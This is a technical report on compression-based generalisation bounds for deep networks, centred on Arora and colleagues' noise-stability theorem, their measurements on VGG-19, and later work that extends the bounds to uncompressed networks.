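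Arora and colleagues re-prove the second bound in about a page by compressing each layer. They delete every singular value smaller than τ‖W‖₂, for a small threshold τ. The deleted part can stretch a vector by at most τ‖W‖₂. The R singular values that remain are each at least τ‖W‖₂, so ‖W‖_F² is at least Rτ²‖W‖₂². R is therefore at most the stable rank divided by τ². The compressed layer has rank R, so it can be stored as the product of an h by R matrix and an R by h matrix, which takes 2hR numbers.

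The remaining question is how small τ must be. The proof assumes that every later layer magnifies the error by its full spectral norm, so to keep the final scores within γ it sets

τ = γ / (e d ‖x‖ × ‖W₁‖₂ × … × ‖W_d‖₂),

where e is 2.718…. Substituting this into 2hR and adding up the layers gives N, apart from a constant.

The assumption is very pessimistic. For example, a network might have 19 layers, each 1,000 by 1,000 with stable rank 10 and spectral norm √2. Suppose that training inputs lie along the directions that each layer stretches most, and that replacing negative numbers with zero halves a vector's squared length each time. Each layer then lengthens the signal by √2 and the zeroing shortens it by the same factor, so its length stays at about 1. But the proof bounds the lengthening by the product of the spectral norms, which is about 724. With a margin of 1, the proof therefore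 only allows deleting singular values below about 1/37,000 of the largest. The resulting bound on how many numbers are needed to store the compressed network is roughly 5 × 10¹⁴, while the original network has 19 million weights.

The worst-case argument is pessimistic, but it applies to every input of bounded length. The compressed and original networks therefore agree outside the training set too, and the bound covers the original network.

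### Noise stability

An error introduced by compression may point in a random direction rather than the one the next layer stretches most. Most of the error then lies in directions that the layer stretches very little. Suppose that each matrix in the imagined network has ten equal singular values and the rest are zero. A signal along those ten directions comes through at full strength. A random vector of the same length has only about a hundredth of its squared length along those ten of the 1,000 directions, so it comes out about a tenth as long as the signal. Arora and colleagues injected noise into the layers of a trained 19-layer image network and found that it shrank rapidly relative to the signal as it passed through the later layers.

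They define the noise sensitivity of a mapping M at an input x as the average squared change in output, relative to the squared length of the output, when random noise scaled to the length of x is added to x. For a matrix W and standard normal noise in each coordinate, the answer is exactly

‖W‖_F² ‖x‖² / ‖Wx‖².

This is at least the stable rank, because ‖Wx‖ is at most ‖W‖₂‖x‖, with equality when x points along the direction that W stretches most.

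Four quantities, each a worst case over the training inputs, extend this idea to a whole network. In their definitions, xᵢ is the vector that layer i produces before the zeroing step σ, so xᵢ = Wᵢσ(xᵢ₋₁).

The layer cushion μᵢ is the largest number for which

μᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖_F ‖σ(xᵢ₋₁)‖ ≤ ‖xᵢ‖

on every training input. A large cushion means that the layer passes the signal on at close to full strength. Comparing the two formulas shows that 1/μᵢ² is the layer's noise sensitivity.

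The interlayer cushion μᵢⱼ does the same for the stretch of network from layer i to a later layer j. Close to any input, that stretch behaves like a matrix, the Jacobian J, whose entries give how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The interlayer cushion is the largest number for which μᵢⱼ ‖J‖_F ‖xᵢ‖ ≤ ‖J xᵢ‖ on every training input. The theorem uses μᵢ→, the smallest value over all j from i onwards.

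The activation contraction c is the smallest number for which ‖σ(xᵢ)‖ ≥ ‖xᵢ‖/c at every layer, so it bounds how much length the zeroing step can remove. If that step removes half of the squared length, as in the imagined network, c is √2.

The interlayer smoothness ρ accounts for noise pushing some numbers across zero, which changes the Jacobian. If noise of relative size 10% arrives at layer i, the output at layer j differs from the Jacobian's prediction by at most 10%/ρ of the output's length, with high probability over the noise. A larger ρ is therefore better. The paper defines ρ as the smallest number with this property, but it should be the largest.

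### The algorithm and the spread of its error

The procedure for compressing one layer, called Matrix-Project, is the dense method from the linear example with matrices in place of vectors. It begins with k random matrices M₁, …, M_k of the same shape as W, whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. These go into the helper string. For each one, the procedure multiplies every entry of W by the matching entry of Mₜ and adds up the results to get a single number zₜ. The compressed layer is

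Ŵ = (1/k) (z₁M₁ + z₂M₂ + … + z_k M_k).

Only the k numbers zₜ count towards q, because the helper string supplies the matrices.

Multiplying out the sum gives, for each weight, a term for Mₜ that contains the weight times (±1)² = 1, plus every other weight in the layer with a random sign. Each entry of Ŵ is therefore the correct weight plus random interference with a standard deviation of about ‖W‖_F/√k. For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer and k = 10,000, the interference is ten times the size of a typical weight, so the individual entries of Ŵ look nothing like those of W. In the imagined network, the layer's output would contain an error about as long as the signal. Because the error points in no particular direction, the next layer would shrink it to about a tenth of the signal.

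For any vectors u and v that do not depend on the random signs, if k = ln(1/η)/εᵢ², then uᵀŴv differs from uᵀWv by more than εᵢ‖W‖_F‖u‖‖v‖ with probability at most η. Arora and colleagues apply this with v as the input to layer i and u as each row of the Jacobian from layer i to layer j. The table shows the resulting error at layer j. The hat on x̂ᵢ₋₁ means that compressing earlier layers has already changed the vector.

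| Limit on the error at layer j | Reason |
|---|---|
| εᵢ ‖J‖_F ‖Wᵢ‖_F ‖σ(x̂ᵢ₋₁)‖ | random signs |
| 2c εᵢ ‖J‖_F ‖Wᵢ‖_F ‖σ(xᵢ₋₁)‖ | earlier errors at most double the length; activation contraction |
| (2c εᵢ/μᵢ) ‖J‖_F ‖xᵢ‖ | layer cushion |
| (2c εᵢ/(μᵢ μᵢ→)) ‖xⱼ‖ | interlayer cushion |

Setting εᵢ = ε μᵢ μᵢ→/(6cd) makes the last line equal to ε/(3d) times the length of the signal. No product of norms appears, because each step compares the error with the signal that actually passes through the network.

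Two more error terms arise because some ReLU inputs cross zero, one for the layer before compression and one for the layer after. The interlayer smoothness ρ limits each to ε/ρ times the length of the signal. If ρ is at least 3d, each is at most ε/(3d) times that length. With the first term, they add up to at most ε/d for each compressed layer and at most ε for all d layers. This is why the theorem requires interlayer smoothness to be at least three times the depth.

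For 19 layers the condition means ρ ≥ 57, so noise of 10% must cause a departure of less than 0.2% from the Jacobian's prediction. The paper's informal argument supports a much weaker claim, that ρ is greater than one for a single layer. By that argument, if the noise behaves like Gaussian noise, ρ is about √h μ/c, which is at most 7 for a layer of width 1,000 with stable rank 10 and c = √2. Arora and colleagues add that in practice few numbers cross zero, which raises ρ. They also expect to be able to replace the condition with the assumption that the departure shrinks faster than the noise.

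Choosing ε to match the margin gives the main theorem. For a fully connected network with ρ ≥ 3d, Matrix-Project produces a compressed network f̂ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L₀(f̂) ≤ L̂_γ(f) + Õ( √( c² d² max‖f(x)‖² × Σᵢ 1/(μᵢ² μᵢ→²) / (γ² m) ) ),

where the maximum is over training inputs and the Õ hides constants and logarithms. As in the general framework, the left side concerns the compressed network and the margins on the right belong to the original. Rounding the numbers zₜ to finitely many values does bring back the worst-case product of norms, but only inside a logarithm, since rounding twice as finely costs just one more bit per number.

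The argument can be refined by putting the starting weights into the helper string and compressing only the change from them. One can also ignore the most awkward fraction ζ of the training examples when measuring the cushions, which adds ζ to the bound.

The hidden factors are large. The lemma behind the theorem gives the total count as

72 c² d² ln(mdh/δ)/ε² × Σᵢ 1/(μᵢ² μᵢ→²).

For the imagined 19-layer network, with the best cushions its matrices allow, 50,000 examples and ε² = 1/2, the count comes to about 5 × 10¹¹ numbers, about a thousand times fewer than the norm-product argument gives. The advantage widens with depth, because the count grows with the cube of the depth while the product of norms grows exponentially. The count is still about 25,000 times the number of weights in the network, so the theorem, taken literally, gives no compression here. Its value lies in the properties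 it identifies. Arora and colleagues leave out constants, logarithms and depth when they evaluate the bound on real networks. In the lecture slides *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning*, Arora (2021) concedes that quantitative bounds remain too weak to explain how networks with 20 million parameters generalise from 50,000 examples. He suspects that a correct argument must take into account the distribution of the data, the training algorithm or both.

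### Convolutional networks

Most image networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies one small filter, a block of weights, at every position in the image, so its weights are already shared, which makes them harder to compress.

Both obvious ways of extending Matrix-Project to convolutional layers fail. Compressing the filter separately for each position multiplies the parameter count by the number of positions, which is 1,024 for a 32 by 32 image. Compressing it once and reusing the result puts the same error at every position, so the errors are correlated, but the analysis of later layers requires them to behave like independent noise.

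Arora and colleagues use an intermediate scheme called p-wise independence. Every position gets its own randomly compressed filter, and any p of these filters are independent, although the whole collection is not. The algorithm picks a random subspace of dimension k × p in the space of all possible filters, then draws the k random matrices for each position from that subspace. All the compressed filters can then be computed from the projection of the original filter onto the subspace, which is k × p numbers. This is p times as many as a single compression needs, and p grows only with the logarithm of the other quantities. For 19 layers, 512 channels and 50,000 examples, p is about 50, well below 1,024.

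The theorem for convolutional networks has the same form as before, with two extra factors in each layer's term. The first is the filter's width divided by its stride, rounded up and then squared, where the stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. The second is β², where β measures how unevenly the image positions influence later layers and is 1 when they all matter equally. The compressed network is no longer convolutional in the usual sense, because it uses a different filter at each position.

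### What the count measures, and why it is not sparsity

Leaving aside the factors that all layers share, layer i contributes 1/(μᵢ² μᵢ→²) to the count for a fully connected network. The definitions put a floor under this number. The first factor, 1/μᵢ², is the layer's noise sensitivity, which is never below its stable rank. The second is never below the layer's width h, for a less obvious reason. The smallest interlayer cushion includes the case j = i, where the stretch of network is empty and the Jacobian is the identity matrix. The identity matrix has a Frobenius norm of √h, so the cushion there is 1/√h, and μᵢ→ cannot be larger. Together,

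1/(μᵢ² μᵢ→²) ≥ width × stable rank.

The case j = i matters because the proof keeps the error small at the layer's own output as well as at later layers. The count therefore cannot fall below this minimum, however strongly the later layers damp noise.

The count therefore behaves like the size of a low-rank factorisation, 2hR, with the stable rank in place of the rank R. It is small when a layer stretches a few directions much more than the rest and the training inputs lie along those directions. The formula does not include the number of weights that are zero or close to zero. A 1,000 × 1,000 diagonal matrix with equal nonzero diagonal entries is 99.9% sparse, but its stable rank is 1,000, so its floor is a million numbers, as many as the matrix has entries. A rank-one matrix of the same size with no zeros has a floor of 1,000.

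The compressed layers are not sparse either. Each entry of Ŵ is a sum of k numbers with random signs, divided by k, so it is zero only if those numbers cancel exactly. The table compares three ways of representing a 1,000 by 1,000 layer using 10,000 numbers.

| Method | Non-zero weights | Rank | Needed besides the 10,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning to 99% sparsity | 10,000 | usually close to 1,000 | positions, about 81,000 bits |
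| Low-rank factorisation | up to 1,000,000 | 5 | nothing |
| Matrix-Project | essentially all 1,000,000 | essentially 1,000 | random matrices, free in the helper string |

Matrix-Project most resembles training in a random subspace, since both describe the weights by their position in a subspace chosen at random beforehand. However, Matrix-Project projects the weights after training. Unlike most pruning methods, it also involves no retraining after compression, as Arora notes. A proof that Matrix-Project works on some network is therefore no evidence that the network would keep its accuracy after pruning. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, which uses pruning, describes the two kinds of compression as very different and leaves open which properties of deep networks allow sparse compression.

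Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Dependent Coresets for Compressing Neural Networks with Applications to Generalization Bounds*, applied the framework to networks that are actually sparse. Their algorithm, CoreNet, resembles the coin tosses of the linear example, except that the odds depend on data. For each unit, it computes the largest share of the unit's total that each incoming weight contributes on any sample input, treating positive and negative weights separately. It then picks weights at random with probability proportional to these shares, sets the rest to zero, and rescales the chosen ones so that the total is right on average. On fully connected networks, it removed about 85% of the weights without significant loss of accuracy for images of digits and clothing, but only about half for CIFAR-10.

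The accompanying bound, like the original theorem, limits the test error of the compressed network. The number of weights it requires in a layer depends on how nearly the positive and negative contributions to each unit cancel. Baykal and colleagues measure this by dividing the sum of the contributions' absolute values by the absolute value of their sum, which gives a ratio of at least 1. They multiply these ratios over the layer and all later layers, then square the result. If the ratio were 3 in each of ten layers, the number of weights required in the first layer would grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Their version keeps the weights sparse, but its bound again contains the kind of product over layers that noise stability had removed.

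## What Arora and colleagues measured

The theorem gives the size of a compressed network based on properties of the trained one, such as how strongly each layer passes on its signal. Arora and colleagues measured those properties in networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and worked out the compressed size for one of them. They calculated their compression percentages from the formula and did not report any network's accuracy after compression.

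### Three networks

They used two standard image architectures, VGG-19 and AlexNet. VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, with about 20.5 million weights in the version for CIFAR-10. AlexNet is older and shallower. They trained for 299 epochs, or passes through the training set, and halved the size of the weight updates every 30 epochs. They also penalised large weights and used dropout, which switches off random units during training, in the fully connected layers.

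All the networks reached 100% training accuracy. On new images, VGG-19 scored 92.45% and AlexNet 77.22%. A second AlexNet, trained on the same images with their labels shuffled, scored 9.86%, about what guessing would give. This comparison repeats the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues on a small scale. The two AlexNets have the same size and training error, so any property that explains success on new images must differ between them.

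Two of the properties differed between the networks. In the network with the true labels, the layer cushion was larger, so each layer passed its signal on at closer to full strength, and the activation contraction was smaller, so the zeroing step removed less of the signal. Both differences lower the theorem's count for that network, which is the one that generalises better. The evidence is qualitative, though. It comes from one pair of networks, and the paper shows how the two properties are distributed over the training images but gives no value of the bound for either network.

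Li, Sun and colleagues (2020) reported the same pattern with more networks in a follow-up, *Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning via Tensor Methods*. They built a version of VGG-16 whose layers store their weights as sums of simple products, and compressed it by deleting the smallest terms. Across 200 models, this reduced the well-trained ones to 31.83% of their original size on average, and those trained on corrupted labels to only 89.7%.

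Arora and colleagues also compared the trained VGG-19 with a randomly initialised copy. Training raised the layer cushion sharply, especially from layer 8 onwards, where about 92% of the weights are. The other properties stayed within a favourable range but improved less. Arora and colleagues infer that the cushion drives generalisation, while the other properties prevent the worst case that older bounds assume.

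### The count for each layer

The paper lists the theorem's count for seven of VGG-19's 19 layers. The last column below, added for this report, gives the smaller of that count and the layer's true size, because a description larger than the layer would not compress it.

| Layer | Actual weights | Effective parameters | Share of actual size | Capped at actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% | 1,645 |
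| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% | 147,456 |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% | 589,824 |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% | 36,921 |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 0.96% | 22,735 |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 1.1% | 26,584 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% | 5,052 |
| Sum | 6,899,392 | 4,195,473 | 61% | 830,217 |

The late layers, which include the largest in the network, shrink to between 1% and 3% of their size. Layer 1 barely shrinks. Layer 4 grows to more than four times its actual size and layer 6 to nearly six times, and together they make up 98% of the uncapped sum.

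The formula shows why the layers differ so much. For a convolutional layer, the count is c²β²⌈κ/s⌉²/(μ²μ→²), where κ is the filter width, s the stride, and β the measure of how evenly image positions influence later layers. VGG-19 uses 3 by 3 filters with a stride of 1, so ⌈κ/s⌉² is 9. Arora and colleagues note that in every layer except the first, the interlayer cushion μ→ sits at the highest value its definition allows, 1/√h, where h is the number of output channels. The count is then 9h(cβ/μ)². The layer itself has 9 weights for every pair of input and output channels, so dividing one by the other gives

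share of actual size = (cβ/μ)² / number of input channels.

β is close to 1 in almost all layers, so what remains is mainly the layer cushion. In layer 12, (c/μ)² is about 4.9 and there are 512 input channels. In layer 6 it is about 1,500, with only 256 input channels.

A convolutional layer multiplies the squared length of random noise by ‖W‖_F² divided by the number of input channels, and the squared length of a training image's signal by at least μ²‖W‖_F². Apart from c² and β², the share therefore compares how strongly the layer transmits noise with how strongly it transmits the least favourable training image. Layer 12 transmits even that image at least ten times as strongly as noise. Layer 6 transmits it more weakly than noise unless c is above 2.4.

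### Why the limit is vacuous

The seven layers have about 4.2 million effective parameters in total, or 830,000 after capping, and the training set has 50,000 images. Even for a network with no training errors, a generalisation bound can be non-vacuous only if the network's description is shorter than the training labels, which take 166,000 bits. At one bit per parameter, the description would be five times too long even after capping.

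The problem extends beyond the early layers. Layers 9, 12, 15 and 18 together need about 91,000 parameters. At two bits each, those parameters would exceed the limit even without the other fifteen layers. If the unlisted early layers don't compress and the unlisted late ones compress like their neighbours, the whole network needs about 2.5 million parameters. That would be an eighth of its weights, but 50 times the number of training images.

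These figures also omit the theorem's depth, logarithmic and constant factors, which Arora and colleagues think are probably artefacts of the proof. They cite other work that improved the dependence on depth in earlier bounds. The table also leaves out the margin factor, max‖f(x)‖²/γ², although their comparison with other bounds includes it.

The margin can at most halve the count, because the difference between two scores is never more than √2 times the length of the whole list of scores. This limit holds for any margin γ that at least one training image exceeds. Depth increases the count far more, since the theorem multiplies it by the square of the depth, which is 361 for 19 layers. Even with the most favourable margin, layer 12, the most compressible in the table, goes from 0.96% of its actual size to 174%. Restoring the depth factor alone is therefore enough to remove the compression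 from every listed layer.

For convolutional layers, the number of stored values also grows with the cube of a logarithm. The logarithm is about 50 for this network, so its cube multiplies the count by roughly 125,000. Arora and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the logarithms, and a more careful proof might remove most of this factor. But the bound would be vacuous even without the logarithms, because the count is already too large.

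*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* later listed the bound as vacuous on MNIST and ImageNet, and Arora said in 2021 that a non-vacuous count of a network's true parameters had "proved elusive".

### Whether the network meets the theorem's condition

For a network of 19 layers, the theorem requires an interlayer smoothness ρ of at least 57. The paper does not establish that VGG-19 meets this condition. Its main text describes 1/ρ as "a small constant", but the theorem needs 1/ρ to be at most about 0.018. The appendix presents histograms of the measured smoothness as verification, but neither the discussion nor the captions give a value for ρ or compare it with 57.

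The table of counts allows a rough estimate of ρ. In the informal argument for a single layer, ρ is about √h μ/c, where h is now the number of input channels. With β near 1, this is one divided by the square root of the layer's share in the table, or about 10 for layer 12, 6 for layer 9 and 0.4 for layer 6. The true values could be considerably higher, because few numbers cross zero in practice. But in layer 6, ρ would have to be about 140 times the estimate to reach 57, so the informal argument can't replace the missing numbers.

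The evidence on β is better, with measured values near 1 in most layers. These are still estimates from randomly sampled positions, whereas the theorem uses the largest value over all positions.

If the condition fails, the proof gives no guarantee for the network, not even a vacuous one, until someone replaces the condition with a weaker assumption. The network may still be easy to compress.

### What "orders of magnitude better" compares

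The paper's abstract describes the new bounds as "orders of magnitude better in practice". Arora and colleagues compare their count of effective parameters with those from four earlier bounds, all of which multiply norms of the weight matrices across layers. They evaluate every bound on VGG-19 and drop depth and logarithms from each, which makes the comparison fair. The closest of the earlier bounds, by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, gives about 10¹⁵ effective parameters, some 50 million times the number of weights in the network.

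The improvement is very large, but both numbers are still far too high to be useful. If the allowance is √(N/m), without constants, 10¹⁵ parameters and 50,000 images give an upper limit on test error of about 14 million per cent. The 4.2 million parameters of the seven listed layers give about 920%. The measured test error was 7.55%. For the allowance to fall below 90 points, the entire network would have to have fewer than about 40,000 parameters.

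The comparison with counting weights is less clear. The theorem's count is lower than the number of weights only if depth and logarithmic factors are left out, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison somewhat unfair. They add that parameter-counting bounds also have an extra dependence on depth.

### The curve over training

Arora and colleagues also tracked the bound during training. After 120 epochs the training error was almost zero, but the test error kept falling. A bound that depended only on the architecture and the training error would have stayed nearly flat. Theirs kept falling, though not as far as the test error, and they conclude that it captures only part of the phenomenon. They suggest that stochastic gradient descent somehow improves their measure even though training does not explicitly optimise it, and leave the explanation to further research.

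They rescaled the bound to the range of the measured error so that both curves would fit on one plot. Rescaling discards the bound's size, so the plot can only show whether the two quantities move together. One training run is also weak evidence that they do, because many properties of a network change steadily during training, and here the step size shrank on a fixed schedule throughout. The AlexNet comparison is more informative because its two networks followed the same procedure but had different labels.

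Li and colleagues found that their own bound followed test error more closely, especially from epoch 150, as the error continued to fall. They too needed separate vertical axes for the bound and the error. At the end of training, their bound was around 10, or 1,000% error, for a network with 14.7 million weights. Their compression rate implies about the same value, since 31.83% of 14.7 million is 4.7 million parameters, and the square root of 94 (4.7 million divided by 50,000) is 9.7.

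## From the compressed network back to the original one

Arora and colleagues' theorem covers the compressed network and not the trained one, unless the compression stays accurate on every possible input, as they say in their first remark on it. PAC-Bayes bounds have the same gap, because they cover a noisy version of the network. Arora and colleagues cite an older paper on this gap, Langford and Caruana's "(Not) bounding the true error".

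Two classifiers can agree on the whole training set and disagree elsewhere. Suppose the inputs are numbers drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "high" above 0.5 and "low" below it. The classifier g(x) = x − 0.5, which answers "high" when its score is positive, is always right. Given 1,000 training examples, we can build a network f that computes the opposite score, −(x − 0.5), everywhere except in a narrow spike at each training example, where the score returns to exactly x − 0.5. Three hidden units can make one spike, so f needs only about 3,000. If each spike is a billionth wide, the spikes together cover at most a millionth of the range, so f is wrong on almost all inputs.

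The two networks give identical scores on every training example, so f compresses to g with no error, and g takes only a couple of numbers to write down. The general framework correctly guarantees that g has a low test error, but f is wrong on at least 99.9999% of new inputs. Ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce such a network, but the framework's conditions allow it.

If f is wrong on some input and g is right, the two must give different answers there. Therefore

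test error of f ≤ test error of g + disagreement rate,

where the disagreement rate is the share of new inputs on which the two answers differ. The training set cannot supply this rate, because training and compression both used those examples to choose f and g. A repair has to limit the difference between the networks on new inputs, either by proof or by measurement.

### Compression that works at every input

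Grønlund and colleagues require more of the compression method. It may use random numbers that do not depend on the training data, but for every network in the family and every input, whether or not the input is a training example, it must reproduce the network's scores to within a relative error ε with probability at least 1 − 1/m over those random numbers.

A weighted vote among simple rules can be compressed by drawing t rules at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and taking the unweighted average of their answers. Hoeffding's inequality gives the required accuracy at t = 2 ln(2m)/ε², which is about 2,300 rules for m = 50,000 and ε = 0.1, even if the original vote combined a million. The draw does not depend on the input, so the method works equally well for training inputs and new ones.

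Let N be the largest number of compressed classifiers that the method can produce, for any one setting of the random numbers, at precision ε = γ/8. Here the margin is the earlier one divided by the length of the list of scores. Theorem 1 of Grønlund and colleagues then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network f in the family and every margin γ ≥ 1/m satisfy

L₀(f) ≤ L̂_γ(f) + O( √(Δ × L̂_γ(f)) + Δ ), with Δ = log₂(N m/δ)/m.

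The left side is now the test error of the original network.

The proof uses the accuracy of the compression twice, once on new inputs and once on training inputs. If f gets a new input wrong, its margin there is zero or less. Compression changes a margin by less than 4ε, except with probability 1/m, so the compressed classifier has a margin of at most 4ε on that input. The test error of f is therefore at most the share of new inputs on which the compressed classifier has a margin of at most 4ε, plus about 1/m. Once the random numbers are fixed, the compressed classifier comes from a list of at most N, and the union bound relates this share to the corresponding share of training examples. A training example on which f has a margin above 8ε keeps a margin above 4ε after compression, except with probability 1/m. Setting 8ε = γ completes the proof. Arora and colleagues' proof has counterparts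 to the union bound and the step on training examples, but not to the step on new inputs.

The spike network is not a counterexample to Theorem 1. A method that is accurate at every input would have to reproduce the spikes, and recording the positions of 1,000 spikes to a billionth takes about 30,000 bits. That makes Δ about 30, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for this network.

Deep networks are harder, because Matrix-Project is accurate only at inputs where the network damps noise well. Requiring accuracy at every input brings back the worst-case product of norms. Grønlund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to let the layer cushion, interlayer cushion and activation contraction vary by input, and require accurate compression only where these are at least as favourable as the worst values in the training set. If this worked, it would carry the main theorem of Arora and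 colleagues over to the original network.

The spike network is a counterexample to the extension as stated. Let the property be 0 at inputs where f and g give the same score and 1 elsewhere. Its worst value on the training set is 0. Replacing f with g leaves the score unchanged wherever the property is 0, and it produces only one compressed classifier. All the conditions therefore hold, and the extended theorem would give f a test error close to zero, but its true test error is almost 100%.

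The faulty step concerns how often new inputs have worse values than the training set. The proof accounts for the number of possible threshold settings but not the number of possible networks. This would be valid if the network were chosen before seeing the data, but training uses the data to choose it. The version for deep networks relies on the same step, so it is also unproven, though it might still be true.

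Even a correct version would not give a useful number for the networks that Arora and colleagues measured. Grønlund and colleagues stress that when every training example has a margin above γ, their allowance is Δ instead of √Δ. This helps when Δ is small. If Δ is 1%, for example, the allowance falls from 10% to 1%. But for VGG-19, the seven published layer counts add up to 84 times the number of training images, so with constants and depth left out, the allowance would rise from 920% to 8,400%.

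### Noise resilience that carries over to new data

Arora and colleagues suggested fixing this by showing that a network with the right properties on the training set also has them on new data, but they left that to future work. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved a result of this kind in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* and obtained a bound for the original network, without adding noise or compressing it.

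The argument uses PAC-Bayes, which compares a randomly perturbed network's behaviour on training data with its behaviour on new data. The comparison can be of error or of any yes-or-no property of a network and an input, such as whether the number arriving at some unit is far enough from zero. If the trained network has such a property on the training data, and small noise in the weights rarely changes it, then the noisy network has it there too. PAC-Bayes extends this to new data. Because noise rarely changes the property on new data either, the trained network must also have it there.

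The last step looks circular because it assumes that noise is harmless on new data, which is what the proof is meant to establish. Nagarajan and Kolter avoid this by proving the properties in order. Their condition, in its later corrected form, covers inputs on which all the earlier properties hold. For these inputs, it must be unlikely that noise changes any property in the next group by much while barely changing the earlier ones. The properties of early layers thus guarantee that noise is harmless to those of later layers. Once all the properties are shown to hold on new data, the margin holds there too, which gives a bound on the trained network's test error.

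The bound avoids the product of spectral norms, but it assumes that the numbers arriving at the units, before negative ones become zero, are not too small in absolute value on the training data. Small numbers are a problem because noise can push them across zero, which switches a unit on or off. The assumption is demanding for a large network. With 19 layers of 1,000 units and 50,000 images, there are about 950 million such numbers. If they are spread smoothly around zero, the one closest to zero is roughly a billionth of the typical size.

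The noise must be small enough not to push even that number across zero, and small noise makes PAC-Bayes bounds loose. If P and Q are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ in every weight, KL(Q‖P) is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Noise ten times smaller therefore makes the allowance ten times larger. By this rough estimate, the bound for a standard image network applies to the original network but is too loose to be useful. Nagarajan and Kolter went on to question whether a broad class of bounds can explain deep learning at all, and a later section discusses their argument.

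### Limiting the difference between the two networks

Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, start from the scores instead of the noise. They consider single-output networks and a loss that changes no faster than the score does. The losses of f and g on new data then differ by at most the typical distance between their scores on new data. This distance is easy to measure on the training set but not on new data. A simple bound on the distance on new data depends on the size of the whole family that f came from, and so again on the total number of weights.

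Their solution is to split the generalisation gap of f into the gap of g and the difference between the two gaps. The gap of g is small because g comes from a small family. The difference between the gaps depends only on how f − g behaves, and if f and g have similar scores, f − g belongs to a small set of functions that are close to zero. Suzuki and colleagues first prove that, with high probability,

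(distance on new data)² ≤ 2 × [ (distance on training data)² + r*² ],

where r* depends on how rich the two families are. They then measure the flexibility of the small set alone, by asking how well its members can match random plus and minus signs on average. Theorists call this measure local Rademacher complexity.

As a result, the bound includes the compression error divided by √n, where n is the number of training examples. With a compression error of 0.1 and 50,000 examples, this adds about 0.0004 to the bound. We can therefore compress more roughly, and use a smaller g, than if the bound added the full 0.1.

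The assumption is that f belongs to a suitably limited family chosen before seeing the data. If that family is the set of all networks of the given shape, r* grows with the number of weights and little is gained. In one of their examples, Suzuki and colleagues assume that the singular values of each weight matrix fall off quickly, so that the j-th is at most a constant times j^(−α), with α above one half. The main term is then roughly the square root of (depth × total number of units × ln n / n), which depends on the number of units instead of the number of weights. For a network with 19 layers of 1,000 units and 50,000 examples, this gives 880%, even with all other factors, including an unspecified constant, set to 1.

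They also apply the method to pruned networks. If g has S non-zero weights and L layers, the term for g is a constant times √(L S ln n / n). For the pruned LeNet-5 of the worked example, with 6,465 weights, four layers and 60,000 images, the square root alone is about 2.2. Counting bits directly gave a limit of 58% for the same network, so much of the looseness comes from the general-purpose inequalities rather than from the network.

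Suzuki and colleagues estimated the effective size of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, but did not turn their bound into an error limit for a trained network. They counted the directions that carry substantial variation in each layer's activity and multiplied the counts of neighbouring layers. The estimate depends heavily on the threshold for "substantial". Summed over all 19 layers, the effective size is about 8,900 numbers if a direction must carry at least a tenth as much variation as the strongest one, about 969,000 at a hundredth, and 2.2 million at a thousandth. Only the first is below the number of training images. The relevant threshold depends on how coarsely one can compress the network before its outputs change, which cannot be determined from the counts alone.

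### Measuring the disagreement on unlabelled data

The disagreement rate can also be measured directly. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) train a simpler network h, the surrogate, for which a good bound is available. They then run the surrogate and the original network f on the same inputs and count how often their answers differ. This needs no labels, because it only compares the two networks' answers. The inputs must come from the same source as the training data, and neither network may have been trained on them.

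Their theorem adds the limit on the surrogate's test error to an upper limit on the disagreement rate. This upper limit is the largest rate at which as few disagreements as were observed would still occur with probability δ. The theorem requires no assumptions about f, which can have any architecture, size or training procedure.

The limit on the pruned LeNet-5's test error was 58%. If that network disagreed with the original on 20 of 2,000 fresh, unlabelled digits, the true disagreement rate would be at most 1.7%, with 99% confidence. The original network's test error would then be at most about 60%, with a combined confidence of 94%. The original network's own description was too long to give any useful limit directly.

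Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to a small image network on MNIST and to ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. The table gives their bounds on the test error of the original networks, averaged over five runs, at 99% confidence. The last two rows give older kinds of bound that apply directly to the original network.

| Source of the limit | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
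| Measured test error, for comparison | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Noisy surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Surrogate trained on a subset grown by an algorithm (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Best surrogate trained on another selected subset | 21.50% | 81.72% |
| Bound from dividing the input space into regions | 86.55% | 90.58% |
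| Bound from the norms of the weights | about 3 × 10⁸ % | about 4 × 10²¹ % |

All the surrogate limits are below the 90% error of guessing. Among the repairs, only this one produces such numbers for real, unmodified networks.

The limits are still several times the measured error, partly because the inequality counts every disagreement between the two networks as a possible mistake by the original. On CIFAR-10 the compressed surrogate had a test error of 14.95%, against 5.84% for ResNet18, so the two must disagree on at least 9.1% of images, mostly because the surrogate is wrong. Adding those 9.1 points to the surrogate's 14.95% gives 24%, and because the surrogate is much less accurate than ResNet18, the method could not have produced a lower limit with it even with unlimited data.

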